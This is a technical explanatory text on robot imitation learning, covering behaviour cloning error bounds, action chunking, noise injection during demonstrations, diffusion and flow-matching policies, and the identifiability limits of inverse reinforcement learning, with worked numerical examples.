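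For continuous actions such as joint angles, the simplest policy predicts one action, $\mu_\theta(o)$, as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative log-likelihood of a row is then $\|a - \mu_\theta(o)\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so minimising it is the same as minimising the squared error.

In use, the policy runs in a loop. The network computes an action from a camera image, the arm moves, and the camera sends the next image. The operator is no longer involved, and the system no longer computes a loss.

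$L(\theta)$ does not measure success at the task. An attempt that ends with the housing on the floor contributes its rows like any other, unless someone deletes it. The loss can even be lower for the worse of two policies. Suppose an attempt has 600 rows, and one of them holds the command that closes the gripper. Policy A gives every recorded action a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among harmless variations, for an average loss of 0.105. Policy B gives 0.99 to the other 599 actions and 0.01 to closing the gripper. Its average loss is 0.018, about a sixth of Policy A's, but it will usually fail to grip the housing and reach the fixture without it.

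### Why errors build up

A policy's mistake moves the arm to a different position and so changes the next image the policy receives, unlike a mistake by a program that labels photographs. If the operator never let the arm get into that position, the demonstrations include no example of what to do there. The policy's own errors create this distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use.

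Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage it can do. Let an attempt last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the policy departs from the operator's action in situations the operator visited. Until its first departure, the policy has met only situations that the operator would have met too, so the error rate from the recordings applies. After that the recordings guarantee nothing, and the worst case is that every remaining step costs 1. If the probability of a departure at step $t$ is $\epsilon_t$, the extra cost is at most

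$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

With $T = 500$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 250 steps, or half of the attempt. A policy reaches this bound if it goes wrong half the time at the first step and never at any other. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it loses all 500 steps in half of its attempts. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the policy never recovers, it goes wrong in 39% of attempts and loses about 107 steps on average.

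*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a much smaller bound, $uT\epsilon$, when $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the operator in control for the whole attempt and hands the steps to the policy one at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$, and only when the policy and the operator would have acted differently. If $u = 1$, the same numbers give 0.5 instead of 250.

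The milder bound depends on mistakes being repairable. If one wrong action knocks the housing off the bench, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again. The milder bound also requires measuring how often the policy errs in the states it reaches itself, but recordings of the operator's own attempts only show how often it errs in the states the operator reached. Someone therefore has to say what the operator would have done in the policy's states, and methods such as DAgger collect those answers.

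### Longer tasks, same number of recordings

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given and leaves out how that rate depends on the recordings. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that training with the log loss can eliminate the penalty for a long task, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025).

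The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose the operator always acts the same way in the same situation, the designer considers $K$ candidate policies, the operator's policy is one of them, and the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and $R$. Training discards every candidate that contradicts a recording. A candidate that would depart from the operator somewhere in a fraction $p$ of attempts survives $N$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. So, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every surviving candidate has

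$$p \le \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{N},$$

and the reward it loses is at most $R$ times this. The length of the attempt does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.01$, the policy departs from the operator in at most 1.8% of attempts, whether they last 50 steps or 500.

This is compatible with the older bound. If $\epsilon$ stays at 0.001 while the task gets longer, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the attempt rises. If instead the number of recordings is fixed, longer attempts also provide more rows to learn from, and the error rate per step falls. Length can still matter through $R$, because when every step earns its own reward, $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the possible loss.

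The result depends on the operator's policy being among the candidates. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cases where it isn't, by training policies to copy an expert that could observe more than they could. Errors grew strongly with the length of the task, whereas Foster and colleagues found little growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert's policy. The paper suggests that a mismatch between the expert's policy and what the learner can represent matters more than a shortage of data. The block outside the camera's view created the same kind of mismatch, because no policy that used only the robot's images could do what the operator did.

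### Actions that never match exactly

In the argument above, a candidate remains only if it chooses exactly the same actions as the operator. Exact matching makes sense for chess moves, but a learner's joint angle will never match an operator's 31.4° to the last decimal place. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. From $N$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/N$ of the function on average, but the probability of matching its value exactly at a new point is zero. In the notation used earlier, $p$ equals 1 however many recordings there are.

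Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors in behaviour cloning can be harmful even when the operator reacts smoothly and the physical system is stable. A system is stable if the effect of a push shrinks by at least some factor $\rho < 1$ at each step. Their theorems assume that the system's dynamics and the operator are smooth and deterministic, and that the learner does not know the dynamics and gets only recordings.

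| The system | The learned policy | Error in use, compared with error on the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable both on its own and under the operator's control | Smooth, uses only the current state, and any randomness is the same in every state | In some problems, at least of order $1.05^T$ times as large, up to a ceiling |
| Stable under the operator's control but possibly not on its own, with enough dimensions for the task's length | Any policy, from any algorithm | In some problems, at least of order $2^T$ times as large, up to a ceiling |
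| Stable under the operator's control, with recordings spread widely enough over the nearby states | Smooth and deterministic, from plain behaviour cloning | At most proportional to $T$, plus a small term for states at the edge of the data |

At 20 commands a second, $1.05^T$ exceeds 1,000 after about seven seconds. The first result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot try anything out on the system.

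The proof relies on two machines that look identical in the recordings. Each has a state with two coordinates, and near the resting position the operator's attempts vary only the second. The learner's small errors push the machine along the first coordinate. For small pushes, a smooth policy's reaction is the push multiplied by some number $a$. For one choice of the machines' settings, each step multiplies the push by $|1.4 + a|$ in the first machine and $|a - 0.9|$ in the second. The push shrinks in both only if $a$ is within 1 of both $-1.4$ and $0.9$, which is impossible because those numbers are 2.3 apart. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, lets the push grow by 15% a step in either machine, or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

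Both machines would settle if they received no commands. But the operator reacts along the second coordinate, and a policy that copies this reaction cancels the link between the coordinates that kept the first machine steady.

In simulations of such a system, the error on held-out recordings fell throughout training, but the policies performed worse when run. Random commands did better than every trained policy. Simchowitz and colleagues designed the system to defeat imitation, so these results are little guide to how often a real robot arm behaves this way. They do rule out a general guarantee, and they show that falling error on recordings is poor evidence that a policy is getting safer to run. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it does not solve the problem because the rounding errors can grow in the same way.

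### Committing to several actions at once

The first row of the table covers only policies that choose a new action at every state. Many robot policies instead predict a chunk, a short sequence of actions, and carry out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that acting in chunks can stop the exponential growth.

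As a rough example, suppose the policy's reaction to its own error multiplies that error by 5. If the arm is stable, with $\rho = 0.8$, and the policy then does not react for $\ell$ steps, the error shrinks by a factor of $0.8^\ell$. After eight steps the overall factor is $5 \times 0.8^8 = 0.84$, so each cycle leaves a smaller error than the last. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of this initial multiplier, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

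According to the theorem, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task, if three conditions hold. The system must be stable without feedback from the policy, and the policy's reactions must be limited in strength. The predicted chunk must be one that a stable policy would produce in some model of the system, even if that model is wrong.

An arm that receives target positions plausibly meets the first condition. If two such arms start a centimetre apart and get the same targets, their motors pull them to the same place. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with exact state information and 100 demonstrations by a software expert, success rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action did not have this effect. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, lacks this stability,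 and chunking badly hurt its performance.

Another reason researchers have often given for chunking, set out in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested this with policies that choose a new action at every step, but from a state several steps old. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they performed about as well as chunked ones, so having fewer decisions cannot be the main reason chunking helps. The two methods share a delay in responding to the newest state.

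The same paper shows that, for smooth, deterministic systems without the extra stability conditions, chunks of $k$ actions reduce the worst-case growth over $T$ steps from $2^T$ to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. The growth is still exponential in $T$, but over 40 steps with $k = 8$ it falls from about a trillion to 59,049.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested how often the stability condition holds on trained systems by introducing action errors and measuring whether they grew or faded, both while the robot finished its chunk and when it replanned. Errors clearly faded in few states, and growth was common among the states with a clear result. This weakens the case that stability fully explains why chunking works. Chunking may also help in other ways, for instance by keeping a policy from stalling where the recordings contain pauses. A drawback is that a robot executing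 eight actions at 20 commands a second ignores new images for 0.4 seconds, which is a long time if the housing starts to slip.

### Disturbing the arm during demonstrations

When the system is unstable without the operator, the table's second row rules out every algorithm that works from ordinary recordings. The recordings themselves have to change. Noise injection does this by disturbing the arm while the operator demonstrates. At each step the operator gives a command $a_t$, the robot executes

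$$a_t + \sigma z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is random and at most 1 in size, and the file stores $a_t$ without the noise. The arm keeps ending up slightly off course, and the file shows what the operator does about it. Files like Flores's, with every spill deleted, contain few such recoveries.

Random noise added to the arm's commands during a demonstration pushes the arm in the same directions as a policy's errors would, because those errors also reach the arm through its commands. The noise moves the arm further where the system magnifies a push, so the recordings cover a wider range of positions there. They cover a narrower range where pushes die out on their own, but there is also less to learn.

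The file should store the clean command, because a policy trained on the noisy one would learn to imitate the shaking. Zhang and colleagues tested both on HalfCheetah, with noise that shifted each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the noisy commands was catastrophic, whereas training on the clean ones improved performance. Some recordings should also have no noise, because noise shifts the average path slightly, and a policy trained only on disturbed attempts can learn that shift no matter how well it fits them.

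The theorem assumes that the dynamics, the operator's policy and the learned policy are all smooth, that the operator keeps the system stable, and that the recordings are an even mix of clean and disturbed. The learned policy's error in use is then at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times its error on that mixture. Larger disturbances (larger $\sigma$) therefore improve the guarantee, up to a limit set by how smooth the system and the operator's policy are. On HalfCheetah, one round of disturbed demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, which queries the expert repeatedly.

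The experts in these experiments were trained programs in simulation, which can correct a push in the next step. If the expert were a person watching delayed video, some of the recorded corrections would come late. Contact also causes difficulty, because the forces change abruptly when a housing touches the rim of a fixture, and the assumption of smoothness no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for highly dexterous work.

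### Two ways round a post

So far the operator has had one right action for each situation. Now suppose two workers record the trip around the guard post, and at the same point one steers at −30 degrees and the other at +30. Both arrive safely. If each supplied half of the recordings, a policy trained on squared error minimises

$$\tfrac12(a + 30)^2 + \tfrac12(a - 30)^2 = a^2 + 900.$$

The minimum is at $a = 0$, which leads straight into the post. Either safe route has a loss of 1,800, twice that of the collision. If the first worker supplied 70% of the recordings, the policy would steer at −12 degrees, an angle neither worker chose.

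The problem comes from pairing the log loss with a single bell curve, which has only one peak. With the same loss, a policy that divided the angles into bins and gave each its own probability would put half the probability on −30 and half on +30. Bins become unmanageable when an action consists of a dozen joint angles over the next second, and robotics has largely turned to diffusion and flow matching, which produce samples from complicated distributions.

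To train a diffusion policy, the program adds a random amount of noise to a recorded action, or to a whole chunk, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the camera image. To generate an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean action remains. In flow matching, the network instead learns which direction to move from noise toward an action. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) describes this as a continuous transport from noise to actions and lists π0, the predecessor of the policy in the block experiment, among the policies that use it. Flow matching often needs fewer steps than diffusion, according to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025).

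Flow matching is the easier of the two to follow with numbers. The program draws a recorded action $a$, a noise value $z$ and a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and blends them:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,z + s\,a.$$

The network receives $x_s$, $s$ and the observation, and learns to predict the direction $a - z$. Its loss is again a squared error, so it still learns an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have led to the blend $x_s$.

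Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 30 degrees. Halfway along, at $s = 0.5$, there is a 73% probability that a blend of 7.5 degrees came from the +30 recording, so the average direction leans towards +30. At $s = 0.8$, the odds that a blend of 12 degrees came from that recording are almost nine million to one. Starting values above zero therefore end at +30 and those below zero end at −30, and the policy steers into the post only if the starting value is exactly zero.

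The policy can now take either route, but it has no basis for choosing between them. It picks one at random, in proportion to how often each was recorded. If the worker who steers at −30 degrees supplied 70% of the data, the robot takes that route 70% of the time, even if the other is quicker or puts less strain on its joints.

The policy may also switch from one side to the other between steps, because it draws a new random number at each step and the image may still be ambiguous. Chunks reduce this by committing the arm to one side until new images resolve the ambiguity. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a related problem in driving. A basic diffusion policy could represent both a left and a right turn but behaved inconsistently in complex city driving without a set route. The paper proposes adding a second branch during training that predicts a single action, to improve what the network learns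 from images, and removing that branch before use.

Policies may average between operators' methods less often than the attention to this problem suggests. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) found few situations with several valid actions in standard simulated benchmarks, and plain regression remained competitive there. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies outperformed plain behaviour cloning even though the expert had only one way of acting, so a diffusion policy's success is weak evidence that its operators used different methods. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tests the design choices of these models separately and notes that the reasons they work well in control are still unclear.

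Large collections of demonstrations from many operators probably contain more variety than the benchmarks do. The collectors can ask every operator to pass the post on the same side, which removes the ambiguity but leaves the robot without an example to follow when a trolley blocks that side. They can also keep both routes and label each recording, so that someone can tell the robot which route to take.

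## Inferring what the operator was trying to achieve

A person who knows the purpose of the trip past the guard post can go round the other side when a trolley blocks the usual one, without needing an example. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that purpose from the recordings in the form of a reward function. A planning program can then look for the actions that earn the most reward with the trolley in the way, or with a different arm. This might also help when the operator is clumsy. If the reward function favours delivering the housing quickly and undamaged, the planner could leave out the detours that a cloned policy copies.

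Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Economists use the same idea to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so economists can learn little from past sales about how people would buy under a low tax, but they can model what buyers want and run the model with a different tax rate.

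### A reward that explains the recordings

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given someone's optimal behaviour, find the reward function that the person was maximising. The learner usually knows the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the situation. It needs a reward $R$ for which the operator's policy $\pi_H$ does at least as well as any other policy,

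$$J_R(\pi_H) \ge J_R(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

The all-zero reward from the first section passes this test because it makes both sides zero. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give another unhelpful solution, which assigns a positive reward to each action the operator took and zero to any other. Only the operator's behaviour is optimal under this reward, but a robot maximising it repeats the operator's choices and has no guidance about the trolley.

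Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but the recordings don't show that the operator's real aim has the widest margin. The method is also too strict for real people, because it requires the observed behaviour to be optimal. If an operator who wants to avoid the post brushes against it once, the true reward is ruled out.

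### Better actions, chosen more often

Most later methods assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the softmax model, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the action plus the expected value of everything that follows if the person goes on choosing in the same way. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely. If one of two actions is better by 1, the person takes it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time when $\beta = 3$.

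This model underlies *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random probability distribution that matches certain averages in the data. Economists arrived at the same formula by assuming that people always choose the option they judge best, but that small private influences, which an observer cannot see, affect their judgment. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts predict the same recordings when the hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution. So we cannot tell from the data whether an operator varies at random or has a momentary reason for each variation.

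To fit the model, a designer usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The features might be seconds elapsed, close passes to the post and housings seated. If each action has a predictable result and there is no discounting, the probability of a whole attempt $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta \cdot \phi(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\beta\,\theta \cdot \phi(\tau'))},$$

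where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features over the attempt and the sum runs over all possible attempts. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these probabilities. Taking the logarithm, averaging over the $N$ recordings and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau^i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\tau)]\right).$$

Training adjusts each feature's weight using the demonstrated feature count minus the count that the model expects. It raises the weight if the operator did something more often than the model predicts, lowers it if the operator did it less often, and stops when the demonstrated and expected counts agree.

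Suppose the arm can pass close to the post in 4 seconds or swing wide in 6, and the operator swings wide in 8 recordings out of 10. Let each second carry a penalty of 1, and let $\beta = 1$. With no added penalty for a close pass, the model predicts one in 88% of attempts, but the recordings show one in 20%. The difference is −0.68, so training raises the penalty for a close pass until it reaches $2 + \ln 4$, or about 3.4. This operator would apparently accept up to 3.4 extra seconds to avoid a close pass, a tradeoff that nobody had written down. The figure depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the same recordings give 2.7 seconds and fit just as well.

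When chance affects the outcome of an action, matching feature counts is no longer quite the same as maximising the likelihood on a finite dataset. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local optimum when matching feature counts, but may when maximising the likelihood. They also prove that with $n$ recordings the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Their error measure largely discounts changes to the weights that barely affect the fit, so a small error doesn't guarantee that every weight is accurate.

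Each training step takes a lot of computation because the program has to work out how a person with the current reward would behave. Rawat and Rust point out that a grid with $N$ points for each of $d$ continuous quantities has $N^d$ situations. An arm with six joints and 100 points per joint has a trillion, not counting the position of the housing. Practical systems replace the grid with approximations such as neural networks.

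A learner that only has to perform in the same workplace may not need the right weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its expected total is the weights $\theta$ multiplied by the expected feature counts, so two policies with the same counts earn the same total whatever $\theta$ is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this to guarantee performance close to the expert's without necessarily recovering the expert's reward. The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the operator wants to avoid a cable that no feature describes, a policy can match every count and still snag it.

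### Rewards that no recording can tell apart

In a changed workplace the right weights do matter, and unlimited recordings may not reveal them. Cao and colleagues proved exactly how much remains unknown, even if the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the probability of every action in every situation. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward

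$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_H(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

explains the behaviour perfectly, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. Every reward that explains the behaviour has this form for some $v$.

With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so $n$ unknowns in the reward remain free. We can tell from the recordings which action is better overall, but not how much of the benefit is immediate and how much comes later.

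Two rewards that fit the same behaviour therefore differ by potential shaping. Shaping gives each situation a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each action. In effect, it pays a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it back on departure.

Suppose an arm can take action $a$, which puts a part in tray L and earns a reward of 1, or action $b$, which puts it in tray R and earns a reward of 0. From either tray, the next step ends the task with a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. Tray R has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0.

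| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$, to tray L | 1 | 1 |
| Action $b$, to tray R | 0 | 10 |
| Ending from tray L | 0 | 0 |
| Ending from tray R | 0 | −10 |
| Total for choosing $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Total for choosing $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total for $b$ if it now leads to tray L | 0 | 10 |

Under both rewards, an operator with $\beta = 1$ chooses $a$ 73% of the time, so no number of recordings can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose someone rearranges the cell so that $b$ also leads to tray L. Then $a$ is still better under the original reward, by 1 to 0, but $b$ is better under the shaped reward, by 10 to 1, because the robot collects the 10 and never reaches the place where it would lose it again.

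The problem is that the shaped reward attaches the bonus to the action $b$. If it gave the bonus only when a part landed in tray R, there would be no bonus after the change, and $a$ would again have the higher reward. But $b$ led to tray R in every recording, so the learner cannot tell whether the bonus is for the movement or for the part's arrival in the tray.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results from finite lists of situations to situations described by continuous values, such as joint angles. Kang covers the same ambiguity in economics, where a standard remedy is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation is known, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers. Setting the reward for standing still to zero everywhere, for example, would be a poor assumption for an arm holding a heavy housing over the floor.

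A deadline can supply the missing information instead. Just before the deadline, a person has almost no future to consider, so their last choices mostly reflect immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing how the policy changes as time runs out can determine the reward up to an added constant, if the value of the final situation is known and the same reward applies at every step. The result also requires that the person can reach every situation within the available time and that the possible sequences of actions are varied enough.

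### Watching the operator in a second workplace

Recordings from the rearranged cell would quickly show which reward the operator had in the tray example. An operator with the original reward would still choose $a$ 73% of the time, but with the shaped reward, the same operator would choose it about once in 8,000 attempts.

Cao and colleagues prove that two workplaces are enough in general to determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the operator has the same reward in both and the workplaces differ in the right way. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The comparison gives one equation for each combination of situation and action, with two unknowns for each situation, so there are usually more than enough equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two sets of recordings as coming from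 two experts who share a reward.

The method works only if the second workplace changes the consequences of actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that it fails if one potential in the first workplace and another in the second turn the original reward into the same new reward, because both rewards then fit both sets of recordings. If only the lighting changes, for example, every action still leads to the same tray as before, so the bonus of 10 for tray R also fits the second set of recordings. If the consequences differ only slightly, the equations have a unique solution in principle, but small errors in the estimated action probabilities produce large errors in the reward.

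Pooling two experts' demonstrations also assumes that the experts want the same thing. If one is paid by the piece and the other by the hour, the theorem doesn't apply, and the calculation may treat a difference in their aims as a difference between their workplaces.

### A clumsy operator or a strange aim

These results all rely on the softmax model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could conclude without assuming any such model. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and captures all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. The pair fits the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi_H$.

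For an operator who usually steers clear of the post, at least three pairs fit:

- the operator wants to avoid the post and is fairly good at it;
- the operator wants to hit the post and consistently chooses badly;
- the operator wants nothing in particular and moves out of habit.

Any reward can explain the observed behaviour when paired with some planner, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. A robot that acts on the wrong pair of reward and planner can do great harm, because it pursues the inferred reward with its own competent planning. For example, if it wrongly infers that the operator was trying to hit a post, it would plan effectively to hit one.

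Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward yields the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The habit explanation consists of a description of the behaviour and a reward of zero, so it is about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the explanation that the operator wanted to hit the post and chose badly is about as simple as the explanation that they wanted to avoid it and chose well.

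Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. Their case against relying on simplicity holds without it, because the reversed explanation is already as simple as the sensible one. That case does assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

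Observing the operator in more workplaces doesn't help here, because a planner that always picks the worst action can do so in all of them. The learner needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour. The softmax model is one such assumption, and with $\beta > 0$ it excludes an operator who chooses badly on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share assumptions of this kind, since people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes.

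### When people are not softmax choosers

Assuming a specific model of how people behave removes this ambiguity, but the model can be wrong. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward. For the softmax model, they identified when this error is harmless to planning. Even with unlimited data, the inferred reward gives the right set of optimal policies only if the person takes the optimal actions most often.

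Inferring an operator's aim can be expected to remove their clumsiness only if the model of the operator describes that clumsiness correctly. A softmax model would treat random slips in different directions as noise and average them out. But if delayed video makes an operator overshoot in the same direction every time, the overshooting looks like a preference, and the model would give moving past the target a higher reward.

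Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, with continuous actions such as joint angles, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, but it means that a close fit to the recordings isn't enough to justify trusting the reward.

An operator can also hold mistaken beliefs about the workplace. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how AI systems with unknown beliefs will act in new environments. Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both. They construct two sets of beliefs that match all the observations, including the rewards. If another drug then fixes the patient's blood pressure at a new level, one set favours the first treatment and the other favours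 the second. The argument is about what behaviour reveals, so it should also apply to people. An operator who swings wide of the post may dislike close passes or may wrongly think the post is wider at the top. These explanations predict different behaviour once someone shortens the post.

### Options that the operator did not have

The denominator of the softmax formula sums over the actions the person could have taken. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) investigates what happens when the learner is wrong about which actions these are. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

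If the shopper saw only one packet, the softmax probability of choosing it is 1 under every reward, so the purchase provides no evidence about their tastes. The robot's conclusion comes entirely from the packet it wrongly added to the list of options. The robot could make the same mistake with an operator whose headset cable is too short for the quickest route.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated 20-by-20 grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from their own list, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. The loss in the table is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real list. Each row averages 24 cases.

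| The robot's list compared with the person's | Where the best demonstration appears | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, all of it on the person's list | Both lists | 0.04 |
| Longer, including the person's whole list | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both lists | −0.001 |
| Longer, including the person's whole list | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

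The median loss was zero in every row, so the wrong list often did not change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, of up to 24.7. In one illustration, the person can choose only between two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes on the robot's list are shorter and have less lava, so the robot infers that the person wants a long route with as much lava as possible.

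Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options when in doubt, since the worst cases occurred when the robot's list left out some of the person's real options. If the person had at least two options and the robot's list includes them all, the robot will see at least one that the person rejected for good reason. The advice is sensible, but it fails in their own peanut example. The robot's list there includes everything the shopper considered and more, but the shopper had only one option, so the robot still draws the opposite conclusion. In another of their experiments, the robot lost 0.67 because it allowed for routes that did not end at the goal, while the simulated person considered only routes that did.

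With a teleoperated robot, designers can reduce this risk by recording what the operator could see and reach, but it is harder to record which routes the operator thought of.

### Keeping every reward that fits

When the recordings fit many rewards, a method can keep them all, in what is called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. This set accurately describes what the data show, but the robot still needs a policy to act on. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing ways of choosing a policy into three groups. The rearranged tray cell can be used to compare them.

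Suppose tray R has an unknown potential $x$ between −10 and 10, and every value in that range fits the original recordings. After the change, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ gives a reward of $x$. The true value of $x$ is 0.

Many methods pick any reward from the set and plan with it. If every value of $x$ is equally likely to be picked, the robot chooses $b$ 45% of the time. Another approach minimises the largest possible loss. Choosing $a$ could lose up to 9 and choosing $b$ up to 11, so the safest policy chooses $b$ with probability 0.45, which limits the expected loss to 4.95. This policy is hardly better than tossing a coin, even though the operator always had a reason to prefer $a$.

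Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best on average over the set is also the best policy for the average reward. The robot therefore only has to plan once. Here the average of $x$ is 0, so the robot correctly chooses $a$. But if the designer had let $x$ range from −5 to 15, the average would be 5 and the robot would choose $b$. The designer cannot tell from the recordings which range is right, because the feasible set has no outer limit.

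Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They derive ranges that favor none of the policies an expert might demonstrate. These ranges are a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but they cannot show that a particular operator's reward is near the average.

### Operators who are known to be imperfect

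Feasible sets can also accommodate mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a number $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, saying how far that person may fall short of the best possible performance. The method keeps each reward for which

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

holds for everyone. It doesn't need a softmax model or a ranking of the demonstrators.

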